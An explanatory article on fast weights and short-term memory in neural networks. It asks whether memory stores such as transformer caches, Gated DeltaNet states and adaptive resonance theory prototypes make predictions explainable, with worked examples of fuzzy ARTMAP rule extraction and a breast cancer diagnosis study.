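# Fast weights and short-term memory in neural networks, and whether they make outputs explainable

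## What are activations, slow weights and fast weights, and what counts as an explanation?

Fast weights are connection strengths in an artificial neural network that change while the network processes an input, so they briefly store information about what it has just received. Most networks instead learn their connection strengths over a long period of training and then keep them fixed, holding information about the current sentence or image only in the momentary outputs of their units. The idea of fast weights dates from the early 1980s, but it has become common only recently, in large language models that must handle very long texts efficiently. Some researchers also claim that separating short-term from long-term memory makes a network's outputs easier to explain.

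### Units, activations and weights

A unit is the smallest working part of a network. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the unit's activation. Suppose a unit has two inputs with weights 0.8 and −0.4, and a function that turns negative sums into zero. Inputs of 1 and 0.5 give 0.8 − 0.2, so the activation is 0.6. With inputs of 0 and 1, the same weights give a sum of −0.4, so the activation is 0.

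Training sets the weights. An algorithm compares the network's output with the desired one, calculates which way to change each weight to reduce the error, and adjusts it slightly. After very many rounds, the engineers usually stop training and the weights no longer change. These are the slow weights, and they hold what the network has learned from its whole training set. Activations hold information about only the current input, and the next input overwrites them unless the network is designed to store them.

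For a long time, research used only these two kinds of variable. Ba, Hinton and colleagues (2016), in *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, saw no good reason for this restriction. They pointed out that working memory lasts from a tenth of a second to minutes, which is too long for neural activity alone (about ten milliseconds) and too short for lasting changes in synapses (minutes to hours), and that real synapses also change at speeds in between. They also argued that a network can store more short-term memory in its connections than in its activations. H units have H activations but H² connections among them, so a network with 100 units can hold 100 numbers in its activations and 10,000 in its connections.

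Early proposals for fast weights gave some weights a higher learning rate. The version used today dates from Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in the early 1990s. As Irie and Gershman (2025) explain in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, a slow network computes a change to the weights of a fast network at every step of the input. The slow network's weights are fixed after training, while the fast network's weights keep changing as long as input arrives. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) instead distinguishes the two by the data used to update them, with fast weights updated on only the most relevant data and slow weights on all of it.

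"Fast" can mislead here because it also has an older use. Stephen Grossberg, who introduced adaptive resonance theory in 1976, calls fast activations short-term memory (STM) traces and learned weights long-term memory (LTM) traces. In *A Path Toward Explainable AI and Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence*, Grossberg (2020) argues that combining the two is key to making his models explainable. An STM trace is an activation, not a fast weight in the sense above, though both store recent information.

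### Four designs and what each one carries forward

Language models read text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The simplest design, a feedforward network, computes its activations layer by layer to produce an output and carries nothing over to the next input.

A recurrent network keeps a list of activations, its state vector, and at each token computes a new state from the old state and the new input:

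$$s_t = \sigma(W^R s_{t-1} + W^I x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, $s_t$ is the state, $\sigma$ is the unit's function, and the matrices $W^R$ and $W^I$ are slow weights. Everything the network retains about the text so far has to fit into the single vector $s_t$.

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which underlies most language models. For every token, a transformer computes two vectors, a key and a value, and adds them to a growing store called the key-value cache. The cache consists of activations that the network keeps instead of overwriting.

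A fast-weight network keeps a matrix, which it adds to at each token and reads by multiplying it with a vector. It stores new items in the same cells as old ones.

| Design | Stays the same after training | Carried from token to token | Size as the text grows | Separate record of each earlier token? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network | all weights | nothing | none | no |
| Recurrent network | all weights | one vector of activations | constant | no |
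| Transformer | all weights | a key and a value per token | grows with every token | yes |
| Fast-weight network | slow weights only | one matrix of fast weights | constant | no |

Vaswani and colleagues used keys and values of 64 numbers each, so every token adds 128 numbers to the cache of one attention unit (a "head"). A fast-weight matrix for the same vectors holds 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers. The cache reaches that size after 32 tokens, and after 1,000 tokens it holds 128,000 numbers while the matrix still holds 4,096. The gap is narrower but still large in whole models. By the figures in *ZGCM-1* (2026), a model of about 7 billion weights with a text of 256,000 tokens needs 32 GiB of cache if every layer uses full attention, and 7 GiB if three in four layers use a fast-weight design instead.

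The drawback of this saving is that a memory of fixed size must compress past tokens, and so loses some of what they contained (*Do Language Models Need Sleep?*, 2026). Many recent models therefore combine fixed-size memory with full attention. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family keeps every fourth layer as full attention and replaces many of the others with Gated DeltaNet, a fast-weight design. *Beyond K/V Caches* (2026) describes the two kinds of short-term memory such a model has at run time. The attention layers hold caches indexed by token position, while each Gated DeltaNet layer holds a matrix that summarizes all its earlier updates, plus a short window of recent inputs. Someone inspecting the model can look up token 500 in the cache, but the matrix has no separate entry for it.

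### How a transformer reads its cache

To use its cache, a transformer computes a third vector for the current token, the query. All three vectors come from multiplying the token's current representation by slow weights. The key works as an address under which the network files something, the value is the thing it files, and the query is the address it uses to look something up. Unlike a postal address, a query need not match any key exactly. The network compares it with every key and takes a blend of the values, in which the best matches count most:

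$$y_t=\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\alpha_{t,\tau}\,v_\tau,\qquad \alpha_{t,\tau}=\frac{\exp\!\left(q_t\cdot k_\tau/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{t}\exp\!\left(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\right)}$$

In this equation, $q_t$ is the query at the current token, $k_\tau$ and $v_\tau$ are the key and value of token $\tau$, and $d$ is the length of the key. The product $q_t\cdot k_\tau$ is large when the query and key point the same way. The softmax turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, called the attention weights $\alpha_{t,\tau}$. Despite their name, they are activations, since the network computes them anew each time. Vaswani and colleagues stack the queries, keys and values of all tokens into matrices Q, K and V and write the equation as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. They divide by √d because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and large scores push the softmax into a range where training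 hardly changes the network's weights.

For example, three earlier tokens might have keys (2, 0, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 0), and values of 10, 20 and 30. A query of (2, 0, 0, 0) has a dot product of 4 with the first key and 0 with the others. Dividing by √4 gives scores of 2, 0 and 0, and the softmax turns these into weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The output is about 13.2, which is mostly the first value with some of the others mixed in.

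People probably took these weights for explanations because there is one for each token, they add up to 1, and they are easy to visualize. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that, as a side benefit, self-attention "could yield more interpretable models".

### Three things one might want explained

If a network keeps recent information in a separate store, whether inspecting that store can show why it produced an output depends on what "why" means. For example, in a task from *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026), a model receives a prompt with eight word pairs, including "mango=wood" and "cherry=steel", followed by a request for the value of mango. The model answers "wood".

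One person may want to know which inputs mattered, presumably the pair "mango=wood" and the word "mango" in the question, but not "cherry=steel". Another may want to know what concept the memory contained just before the answer, such as whether part of it represented "the word to look up is mango". A third may want to know why the network used that content as it did, that is, how its weights turned "mango" into a lookup and the lookup into "wood". Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. A list of influential tokens doesn't show what the network computed from them, and a memory can contain a recognizable concept that no later computation uses.

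The usual tool for the question about inputs is attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to an output. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) also uses the word for scores on training examples and internal components. Attribution is trivial in the small unit above because the inputs' contributions, 0.8 and −0.2, add up to the activation of 0.6. The output of a network with many layers doesn't divide so simply among its inputs, so attribution methods approximate each input's contribution. Perturbation methods change or delete an input and measure what happens to the output; an early one covers parts of an image with grey squares. Gradient methods compute how much the output would change if each input changed very slightly. They need much less computation because they take one or a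 few passes through the network instead of one per input.

Deleting inputs one at a time can miss inputs that matter. If a network answers "yes" whenever either of two words appears, and both are present, deleting either one changes nothing, so both get a score of zero. Methods built on the Shapley value, an idea from game theory, avoid this by averaging each input's effect over all combinations of inputs, which here would give each word half the credit. But the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable, so these methods too have to approximate. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, that different methods can also disagree substantially about the same prediction, and that even a good score shows that an input mattered without showing how the model used it.

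### Faithful or merely convincing

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what determined the output, and plausible to the degree that people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing the two is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but wrong about what drove the prediction, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

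Testing whether explanations make people perform better also fails to show that the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Human judgement of an explanation measures its plausibility, because anyone who could tell by looking whether it was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

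Memory stores are usually claimed to make a network explainable by design. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a claim of inherent interpretability has to pass the same tests as an explanation added afterwards. Because an explanation simplifies, it will be wrong on some inputs, so they want researchers to measure how faithful a method is, and where, instead of looking for a single counterexample. That seems the fair standard for memory stores too.

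### Why interventions count for more

Much of the evidence about the insides of networks is correlational. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from a model's activations. If it succeeds, they know that the property can be decoded from those activations. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that refuses some requests. If the activations in one layer predict refusal, that layer might be producing the refusals, or an earlier layer might be driving both the refusals and the activations while this layer contributes nothing. To find out which, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the refusals change. A picture of attention weights is similarly limited because it shows the weights from a single run, not what the model would have done with different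 weights.

Interventions come in two basic forms. Barez and colleagues call a component necessary for a behaviour if deleting it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when the researcher replaces everything else with reference values. Deletion is easier to run, but its results are easier to misread because another part of the network may take over the deleted component's role.

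Zeng and colleagues found this with the word pairs. In the nine-billion-weight Qwen3.5 model, an attention layer about halfway through does the first successful lookup, immediately after a block of three Gated DeltaNet layers. When they zeroed that block's output, the share of the attention layer's attention on the right pair fell from 0.83 to 0.06. The model still answered correctly every time because later attention layers compensated, but its margin for the right answer halved. Accuracy alone would have suggested that the block had no effect. In a smaller Qwen3.5 model without this redundancy, the same deletion reduced accuracy to 0.13.

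So they ran two prompts with the same eight pairs but different questions, and replaced the block's output at the last token in the second run with its output from the first. The second run then gave the answer to the first prompt's question in 97% to 99% of cases, depending on the list's layout. In the main layout, no other block had any such effect. This shows that the block's output determines which pair the model looks up, which neither the deletion nor a picture of the attention weights could have established. It does not show sufficiency in the strict sense of Barez and colleagues, because the rest of the network kept running normally. Replacing the block's recurrent state, which is the fast memory itself, also redirected the answer, so the contents of a fast store can determine the output, at least for lookups in a short list.

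## How does adaptive resonance theory tie a prediction to attended features?

In the word-pair experiments, researchers had to swap memory contents between two prompts to find out what a fast memory was doing. Grossberg argues that networks built on adaptive resonance theory (ART) don't need such swaps, because a person can read the basis of a prediction from the network's activity and weights. ART began as a theory of how brains learn to recognize things. *A Survey of Adaptive Resonance Theory Neural Network Models for Engineering Applications* (2019) reviews the many algorithms it has inspired. These algorithms share the principle that a network changes its weights only after it finds a stored pattern that fits the input or sets aside an unused unit for a new one. Grossberg offers this as a solution to what he calls the stability-plasticity dilemma, the problem of learning new things quickly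 without losing old ones.

When an ART network classifies an input, a matching process switches off some of the input's features. Those that stay active are the attended features, and together they form the critical feature pattern, which is a short-term memory (STM) trace. Grossberg argues that this pattern shows what the category has learned, which features it will prime in future and which features control the predictions that follow from it. He also claims that in a version of ART called fuzzy ARTMAP, a user can translate the long-term memory (LTM) traces, which are the learned weights, into IF-THEN rules at any stage of learning. These rules predict an outcome from combinations of features within given ranges. A hospital that wanted to predict how long patients would stay could read the rules before deciding whether to trust the predictions.

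### The search cycle

An ART network has a feature layer, where each unit stands for one feature of the input, and a category layer, where each unit stands for one category. Connections run both ways between the layers. The bottom-up weights determine how strongly a set of features activates each category. The top-down weights store each category's prototype, the set of features the network has learned to associate with it. A separate orienting system can shut down a category that fits the input badly.

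Suppose a network sorts animals by features that are either present or absent, and has learned two categories. The prototype of category 1 is fur and tail. The prototype of category 2 is fur, tail, whiskers, claws and stripes. The next animal has fur, a tail, whiskers, claws and a collar.

These five features become active and send signals up to the category layer, where the units inhibit one another until only one stays active. In Carpenter and Grossberg's patent *Pattern recognition system* (1992), a category's score is the number of features its prototype shares with the input divided by the number of features in the prototype, apart from some small constants. The category with the highest score wins. Category 1 scores 2/2 and category 2 scores 4/5, so category 1 wins even though it shares fewer features with the animal.

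The winning category then sends its prototype back to the feature layer as an expectation, and the ART matching rule determines which features stay active. The expectation excites the prototype's features and inhibits the whole layer. A feature that is both present and expected receives two excitatory signals and one inhibitory signal, so it stays active. A feature that is present but unexpected receives one of each, so it becomes inactive. For a feature that is expected but absent, the expectation's excitation and inhibition roughly cancel, so it doesn't become active, but it stays primed and will respond quickly if it appears. Under category 1, only fur and tail remain active.

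The original binary version, ART 1, gets the same result with the 2/3 Rule, which Carpenter and Grossberg (1993) describe in *Adaptive Resonance Theory*. Each feature unit can receive the input, the expectation and a "gain" signal that goes to all units alike, and it needs two of the three to become fully active. The gain signal lets a new input activate its features before there is any expectation.

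The orienting system now compares the number of features still active with the number in the input. Here the ratio is 2/5, or 0.4. If the network requires at least 0.7, the match fails, and the orienting system sends a burst of activity that switches category 1 off for as long as the input lasts. Its expectation disappears too, all five features become active again, and the competition restarts without category 1. Category 2 wins, and its expectation leaves fur, tail, whiskers and claws active. The ratio is now 4/5, or 0.8, so the match succeeds. The four features and the category keep each other active, which Grossberg calls resonance, and this state lasts long enough for the weights to change. If category 2 had failed too, the search would have moved on to an unused category unit.

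For the top-down weights, Grossberg (2013), in *Adaptive resonance theory*, gives this learning law:

$$\frac{dz_{ij}}{dt}=M\,f(x_i)\,\bigl[h(x_j)-z_{ij}\bigr]$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the weight from category $i$ to feature $j$, $x_i$ and $x_j$ are their activities, $f$ and $h$ turn activities into signals, and $M$ sets the speed of learning. While category $i$ is inactive, $f(x_i)$ is zero and its weights don't change. While it is active, each weight moves towards the current signal of its feature. The network therefore copies the attended features into the prototype rather than the input itself. In the example, the weight for stripes falls towards zero because the stripes unit is inactive, and the collar doesn't enter the prototype because the matching rule has suppressed it. If learning runs to completion, the prototype for category 2 becomes fur, tail, whiskers and claws, which are exactly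 the active features.

An established prototype can lose features in this way but never gain them. An unused category starts with large top-down weights to every feature, so it can match any input. Learning then prunes these weights to the features of the first input the category receives.

When the weights settle completely during a single input, ART researchers speak of fast learning. LTM traces can thus change much sooner than the slow weights of a language model. They still aren't fast weights in the sense introduced earlier, because their job is to keep what the network has learned, not to hold a passing record of recent input. (Grossberg's equations also include a medium-term memory, which weakens a pathway with use and so helps to end a resonance.)

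### How good a match has to be

The required ratio, 0.7 in the example, is the vigilance parameter, ρ. Grossberg writes |I| for the total activity of the input and |X*| for the total activity of the features that survive matching. The input excites the orienting system with strength ρ|I|, while the surviving features inhibit it with strength |X*|. A search starts when

$$\rho\,|I|-|X^*|>0,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad \rho>\frac{|X^*|}{|I|}.$$

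For the animal, the excitation is 0.7 × 5 = 3.5. Before any category responds, all five features are active and the inhibition is 5, so the orienting system stays inactive. Category 1 reduces the inhibition to 2, which leaves a net excitation of 1.5 and triggers the reset. Category 2 reduces it only to 4, so there is no reset and resonance can develop.

Because the test uses a ratio and not a count of mismatches, the same mismatch can matter in a simple pattern but not in a complex one. Carpenter and Grossberg (1986), in *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, compare two patterns of three features that disagree at one feature with two patterns of 31 features that disagree at the same one. The match is 2/3, or 0.67, for the short patterns and 30/31, or 0.97, for the long ones. At a vigilance of 0.8, the network would put the short patterns in separate categories and keep the odd feature as part of a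 prototype. It would put the long patterns in one category and drop the odd feature as noise. The phrase "critical feature pattern" reflects the fact that whether a feature is critical depends on the pattern around it. It also depends on what the network has learned before, so a feature that two inputs share can appear in the explanation of one and not the other.

Vigilance also sets how general the categories become. Grossberg describes simulations from 1987 in which he and Carpenter presented the letters of the alphabet to ART 1 as patterns of black and white pixels, with no labels and a high learning rate. At a vigilance of 0.5, the network sorted the first 20 letters into four categories. A, B, C and D were among the letters in category 1, and E, G and H were in category 2. At 0.8, the network sorted the same letters into nine categories, and C started its own category instead of joining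 A and B. A vigilance of 1 would give every letter its own category. In both runs, the prototypes became more abstract as more letters joined their categories, though at 0.8 they stayed closer to the letters.

This limits what the attended features can explain. At a vigilance of 0.5, matching can suppress up to half of a letter's black pixels, and at 0.8 at most a fifth. Once B shares a category with A, C and D, its attended features are the pixels all four letters share. These explain why B is grouped with the other letters, but not what distinguishes it from them. Raising the vigilance makes the explanations more specific but creates more categories to inspect.

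### What happens without expectations

A category is of little use in an explanation if the pattern it stands for keeps changing. Another of the 1987 simulations shows how this can happen in a network without top-down expectations. Carpenter and Grossberg constructed four patterns, A, B, C and D, with A containing all the features of the other three. They presented the patterns repeatedly in the order A, B, C, A, D. In each round, category 1 coded A the first time it appeared and category 2 coded it the second time. The coding never settled, however often they repeated the sequence.

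The problem arises when A activates a category that has learned one of the smaller patterns. Without the matching rule, A's extra features enter the prototype and overwrite it. With the rule restored, the expectation suppresses those features first, and in the simulation the coding became stable. Grossberg notes that infinitely many sequences cause the same instability. But he and Carpenter designed those sequences to cause it, and the simulation doesn't show how often it would occur with ordinary data. It does show that the network needs the matching rule to keep its categories stable, not just to produce a readable list of features.

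### From categories to predictions

The networks described so far only sort inputs. To make predictions, ARTMAP links two ART networks through a set of learned associations called a map field. One network might form categories of pictures and the other categories of spoken names. A picture activates a visual category, which activates a name category through the map field. The name category's top-down weights then activate the sounds of the name. In the hospital example, one network would categorize symptoms, treatments and test results, and the other would categorize lengths of stay.

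Several input categories can lead to the same prediction. Carpenter and Grossberg (1993), in *A Neural Network Architecture for Autonomous Learning, Recognition, and Prediction*, propose explaining a prediction by tracing the learned associations back to these categories. Each category is one "reason" for the prediction, and its prototype gives the features that make up that reason. For example, if the inputs are biochemicals and the outputs are their effects on behaviour, different chemicals may have the same effect for different chemical reasons, and each reason can have its own category. When a particular chemical comes in, the competition leaves only one category active, so the user can also see which reason the network applied to it.

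Fuzzy ARTMAP does the same for features measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Its categories come from fuzzy ART. For each feature, Carpenter, Grossberg and Rosen (1991), in *Fuzzy ART*, take the smaller of the input value and the weight, because the network can no longer simply count shared features. They also use complement coding, which gives the network $1-a$ along with every feature value $a$, so an input with M features becomes a list of 2M numbers that always add up to M.

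Without complement coding, weights shrink towards zero as learning goes on, the shrunken categories match fewer and fewer inputs, and the network keeps creating new ones. Complement coding prevents this and also lets a prototype record that a feature must be absent. If every member of a category lacks a feature, the weight on the feature's complement stays high. If some members have it and others don't, the weights on the feature and its complement are both low, and the feature hardly affects membership.

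With fast learning, the whole procedure comes down to three formulas:

$$T_j=\frac{|I\wedge w_j|}{\alpha+|w_j|},\qquad \frac{|I\wedge w_j|}{|I|}\ge\rho,\qquad w_j^{\text{new}}=I\wedge w_j^{\text{old}}$$

The symbol ∧ takes the smaller number at each position, the bars add up the numbers, and α is a small positive constant. The network first tries the category with the highest $T_j$. If that category passes the vigilance test in the middle, the network updates its weights by the formula on the right. If not, it tries the category with the next highest $T_j$. Unused categories have weights of 1 everywhere, so they always pass.

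### Reading a rule from the weights

Suppose the hospital uses two blood test results, both scaled from 0 to 1, and sets the vigilance at 0.8. The first two patients have short stays and the third has a long one.

| Patient's results | After complement coding | Match with category 1 | What the network does |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.6) | (0.3, 0.6, 0.7, 0.4) | none yet | starts category 1 |
| (0.5, 0.7) | (0.5, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3) | 1.7 / 2 = 0.85 | accepts the match and updates category 1 |
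| (0.9, 0.2) | (0.9, 0.2, 0.1, 0.8) | 0.9 / 2 = 0.45 | resets category 1 and starts category 2 |

After the first patient, the weights of category 1 equal the coded input. For the second patient, the smaller of the weight and the input at each position is 0.3, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, which add up to 1.7. Dividing by 2, the total of any coded input here, gives a match of 0.85. The match is above 0.8, so those four numbers become the new weights.

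The first two weights are the lowest results seen in the category so far. Subtracting the other two from 1 gives the highest, 0.5 and 0.7. So the weight vector describes a box that runs from 0.3 to 0.5 on the first test and from 0.6 to 0.7 on the second. The map field links category 1 to "short stay", which gives the rule IF the first result is between 0.3 and 0.5 AND the second is between 0.6 and 0.7, THEN expect a short stay. Category 2 is still a single point, so its rule covers only the third patient's results.

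If a new member falls outside the box, the box stretches just enough to include it. Vigilance limits this growth. Carpenter and colleagues prove that the lengths of the sides can add up to at most M(1 − ρ), which here is 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. The sides of category 1's box already add up to 0.3. In one of their simulations, with random points in a square and a vigilance of 0.4, the limit was 1.2, and eight boxes eventually covered the whole square. With many features, the limit allows very uneven rules. At a vigilance of 0.8 and 100 features, the sides can add up to 20, so a rule could allow every feature a range of 0.2, or ignore 20 features completely and require exact values for the other 80.

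Carpenter and Grossberg say that the IF-THEN rules "completely characterize" the system's decisions. That is too strong if the rules are just the ranges of the boxes. A patient with results of (0.55, 0.7) is outside the box for category 1 but has a match of 0.825, so the network accepts the patient into category 1 and predicts a short stay. Their wording of the rule allows for this, because its IF part covers any features that would lead the network to select the category. But to apply that rule, the user also needs to know the vigilance and the other categories, which makes it more complex than a pair of ranges.

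### When the prediction is wrong

A fourth patient has results of (0.4, 0.65), which are inside the box for category 1, but stays for a long time. The match with category 1 is 0.85, and the network wrongly predicts a short stay. Fuzzy ARTMAP then raises the vigilance to just above 0.85, which is called match tracking. Category 1 now fails the vigilance test, and so does category 2, with a match of 0.525. The network therefore creates category 3 at (0.4, 0.65) and associates it with a long stay.

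The increase is the smallest one that will trigger a new search. Carpenter and Grossberg call this minimax learning, because it keeps categories as general as possible while reducing errors. It also lets the network learn a rare case that looks like many common ones, such as the first patient in a new epidemic. They find that typical databases produce a few broad rules and a number of narrow ones for special cases.

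Broad and narrow rules can overlap, as they do here. If another patient has results of exactly (0.4, 0.65), the boxes for categories 1 and 3 both contain the point. With a very small α, the network chooses the smallest box that contains the input, so it predicts a long stay. Someone who read only the rule for category 1 would expect the opposite. The rules are therefore more like a general rule with exceptions than a list of independent rules.

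The boxes also depend on the order of the training examples. *Fuzzy ARTMAP*, the paper that introduced this network, recommends training it several times with different orders and letting the networks vote, which improves the predictions and gives an estimate of their probability. To trace a prediction made by vote, though, the user would have to read a box from each network instead of just one.

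### What the active features explain and what the weights explain

The attended features show which parts of the input agree with the category the network accepted. The network uses their total activity to decide whether to keep the category, so they help produce the prediction, unlike an attribution score calculated afterwards. With fast learning, they also show what the category has learned, as Grossberg says, because the network has just copied them into the prototype. With slower learning, the attended features and the prototype may not match exactly. Carpenter and colleagues offer an option in which a category learns its first input completely and later ones only partly, so that a single noisy input can't erase a feature. The prototype may then contain features that aren't currently active.

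The attended features don't show why the network rejected other categories. Suppose the animal with the collar also wore a bell and a coat. Category 2 would then match only four of its seven features, or 0.57. With no other category to try, the network would start a new one, with all seven features attended. That pattern wouldn't show that the animal would have gone into category 2 without the bell and the coat. To find this out, the user would have to redo the test using the prototype of category 2 and the vigilance.

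The weights contain this more general information, since the prototypes specify what each category requires, including the ones that lost, and the map field specifies which outcome each category leads to. But the user can't tell from the weights alone which category the network chose for a particular patient. For the patient with results of (0.4, 0.65), the activity shows that category 3 won and that its prototype matched perfectly. The weights show that category 3 leads to a long stay, and that the patient also fits category 1, which leads to a short one. To explain why the network predicted a long stay, the user needs the activity, the weights and the rule that the smaller box wins.

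## How good are adaptive resonance explanations in practice?

The hospital example involved only four patients and two blood tests. Real data sets produce far more categories, so researchers usually simplify a fuzzy ARTMAP network before they read rules from it. An early paper, *Rule Extraction, Fuzzy ARTMAP, and Medical Databases* (1993), describes two steps for doing this. Pruning deletes the categories with the lowest confidence scores. Rounding the remaining weights to a limited set of values then makes the rules easier to read. On a database for predicting diabetes, networks pruned to about a third of their original size predicted better than the full ones, and rounding made the predictions only slightly worse.

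Both steps change the network, so the rules describe the simplified network. A hospital that wants to rely on the rules has to use that network instead of the original.

### Forty-four rules for breast cancer

Downs, Harrison and Cross (1998), in *A Decision Support Tool for the Diagnosis of Breast Cancer*, show what the rules look like in a real application. For each of 600 breast samples, an experienced pathologist had examined the cells under a microscope and noted whether each of ten features was present. The researchers trained ten simplified fuzzy ARTMAP networks on 375 of the cases, presenting them in a different order to each network. They used another 125 cases to decide which categories to prune and the last 100 for testing.

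Downs and colleagues pruned with a method they credit to Carpenter and Tan, which averages a usage score and an accuracy score for each category. The usage score is the number of training cases the category covers, divided by the number covered by the largest category with the same outcome. The accuracy score is how often the category predicts correctly on separate cases, divided by the rate for the most accurate category with the same outcome. If a category covers 10 cases and the largest covers 40, its usage score is 0.25. If it is right 60% of the time and the most accurate is right 80% of the time, its accuracy score is 0.75. The average is 0.5, just enough to meet the threshold they used. Pruning reduced the networks from 91 categories to 27 on average.

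The complete system, which passed each case through several pruned networks, classified 95 of the 100 test cases correctly. The pathologist got 94 right. No system could have done much better, because some samples with identical features had different outcomes, which limited accuracy on the full data set to 96.3%.

The five most accurate pruned networks contained 44 different rules between them. One rule classifies a sample as malignant if its cell nuclei are enlarged, vary in size and have several prominent nucleoli (small dense bodies inside the nucleus). The researchers found that 39 of the rules agreed with published diagnostic criteria. One of the other five predicted a benign result from variation in nuclear size alone, which is normally a sign of cancer. The researchers suspected that a harmless change in a few of the cells was responsible and that the yes-or-no coding of the features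 was too crude to record it, so the rule helped them find a possible weakness in their data.

### Do the rules describe what the network does?

Agreement with a textbook shows that a rule is plausible but, by Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, not that it is faithful to the network. Accuracy doesn't show faithfulness either, because a rule can predict the outcome well and still misdescribe how the network reached it. This limits what we can conclude from *Cascade ARTMAP* (Tan, 1997), which reports that rules from a related network were more accurate and much cleaner than rules from KBANN, a network that learns from its errors.

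The breast cancer rules show how this can happen. Any sample that meets the three conditions for cancer above also meets the single condition of the odd benign rule, since its nuclei vary in size, so the two rules contradict each other if read literally. The network avoids the contradiction because it compares the whole sample with each prototype, and a prototype can also record which features are absent, while the published rules list only those that are present.

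The network can also accept a sample that doesn't fully meet the conditions, as it did with the hospital patient just outside the box. Downs and colleagues trained the networks at a vigilance of 0.9 but lowered it to 0.6 for predictions so that every sample would match some category. At that setting, a sample can differ from a prototype on up to four of the ten features and still match.

A feature can appear in a rule for cancer without being evidence of cancer. Foamy macrophages, a type of immune cell, generally indicate a benign lesion, yet their presence appears in 12 of the 32 rules for malignant samples. With fast learning, a prototype keeps whatever all its members have in common, so if every sample in a malignant category happens to contain foamy macrophages, they stay in the rule.

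To see whether this feature was useful, the researchers trained new networks without it. Accuracy fell from 85.3% to 82.2%, but the difference was not statistically significant. (Both figures are low because the researchers had deliberately weakened the networks to make changes easier to detect.) This experiment tests how accurate a new network can be without the feature, but not whether the original network relied on it. To test that, they would have had to change the feature in the trained network's inputs and see which predictions changed. Ten yes-or-no features give only 1,024 possible inputs, so they could have checked them all.

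### A category for almost every example

Twenty-seven rules are still few enough to read, but fuzzy ARTMAP can create many more. In *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (2026), Cairns, Brito da Silva and colleagues trained it on 60,000 images of handwritten digits, showing it each image once. At a vigilance of 0.9, it classified about 95% of new images correctly but created about 56,000 categories. Most of its rules therefore classify a new image by its resemblance to one particular training image. Each category's box has a range for each of the 784 pixels, which makes about 44 million ranges in total. *A Fast Interpretable Fuzzy Tree Learner* (2025), on a different kind of rule-based classifier, describes even hundreds of rules as much harder to understand than a handful.

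Noise is a common cause of this growth. When an example has the wrong label, match tracking treats it as an exception and may create a new category for it. High vigilance can also add categories on clean data, because it allows only small boxes. Lowering vigilance reduces the number of categories, though Cairns and colleagues found that settings below 0.5 gave poor accuracy.

Pruning worked well for the breast cancer networks, but it would be harder with 60,000 images in 56,000 categories. Most of these categories cover a single image, so usage scores can hardly distinguish the useful ones from the noise. Pruning can also delete the categories for rare cases that fuzzy ARTMAP is supposed to learn, such as the first patient in an epidemic. That patient's category has a very low usage score, so pruning will keep it only if it predicts well on the separate cases, which may not include another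 such patient.

Other researchers simplify the rules after extracting them. *Fuzzy ARTMAP Rule Extraction in Computational Chemistry* (2009) does this to help the rules generalize from small training sets. Several categories can also jointly represent an input, so that the network needs fewer categories. But predictions are then harder to explain, because each one no longer comes from a single category.

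### The same data in a different order

The breast cancer study also shows how much the rules depend on the order of the training cases. The five networks learned from the same 375 cases, but only six of the 44 rules appeared in all five, and 17 appeared in just one or two. A doctor with a different network could have received a different explanation for the same patient, even if the diagnosis was the same.

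*A Survey of Adaptive Resonance Theory Neural Network Models for Engineering Applications* lists many remedies for order dependence but still describes it as an open problem. Some researchers choose the order in advance, for example with a clustering method or a genetic algorithm. Others merge similar categories afterwards. After a wrong prediction, a variant called biased ARTMAP temporarily gives less weight to the features that were most active when it made the mistake. Fixing the order makes the rules reproducible, but another order might have produced equally accurate rules that look quite different.

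Downs and colleagues had five networks vote, which makes the explanation longer but also shows which rules recur. A rule that all five found is less likely to result from the order of the training examples than a rule that only one found.

### Rules over pixels and learned features

The breast cancer rules are readable largely because the networks received only ten named features that a pathologist had already recorded for each sample. These features also depend on the observer. When six pathologists each described the same 50 new samples, the networks' accuracy ranged from 86% to 96%, although the differences were not statistically significant.

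A rule over the pixels of an image is hard to interpret because each condition means little on its own. The rule might require pixel 312 to be between 0.2 and 0.3, with similar conditions for 783 other pixels. The whole prototype can instead be displayed as an image, which may be enough to see what the category has learned when the images are handwritten digits.

Many current systems first use a separate trained network to convert an image into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. There may be hundreds of these numbers, and individually they usually have no obvious meaning. *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (2026) addresses this problem for images of the digestive tract, using a classifier that isn't based on adaptive resonance. Its rules refer to prototypes instead of individual numbers, and the researchers display each prototype as the closest real patch from the training images.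 One rule classifies a patch as abnormal if it is very similar to a certain abnormal prototype and not very similar to a certain normal one. On one data set, the classifier had 35 rules with at most six conditions each.

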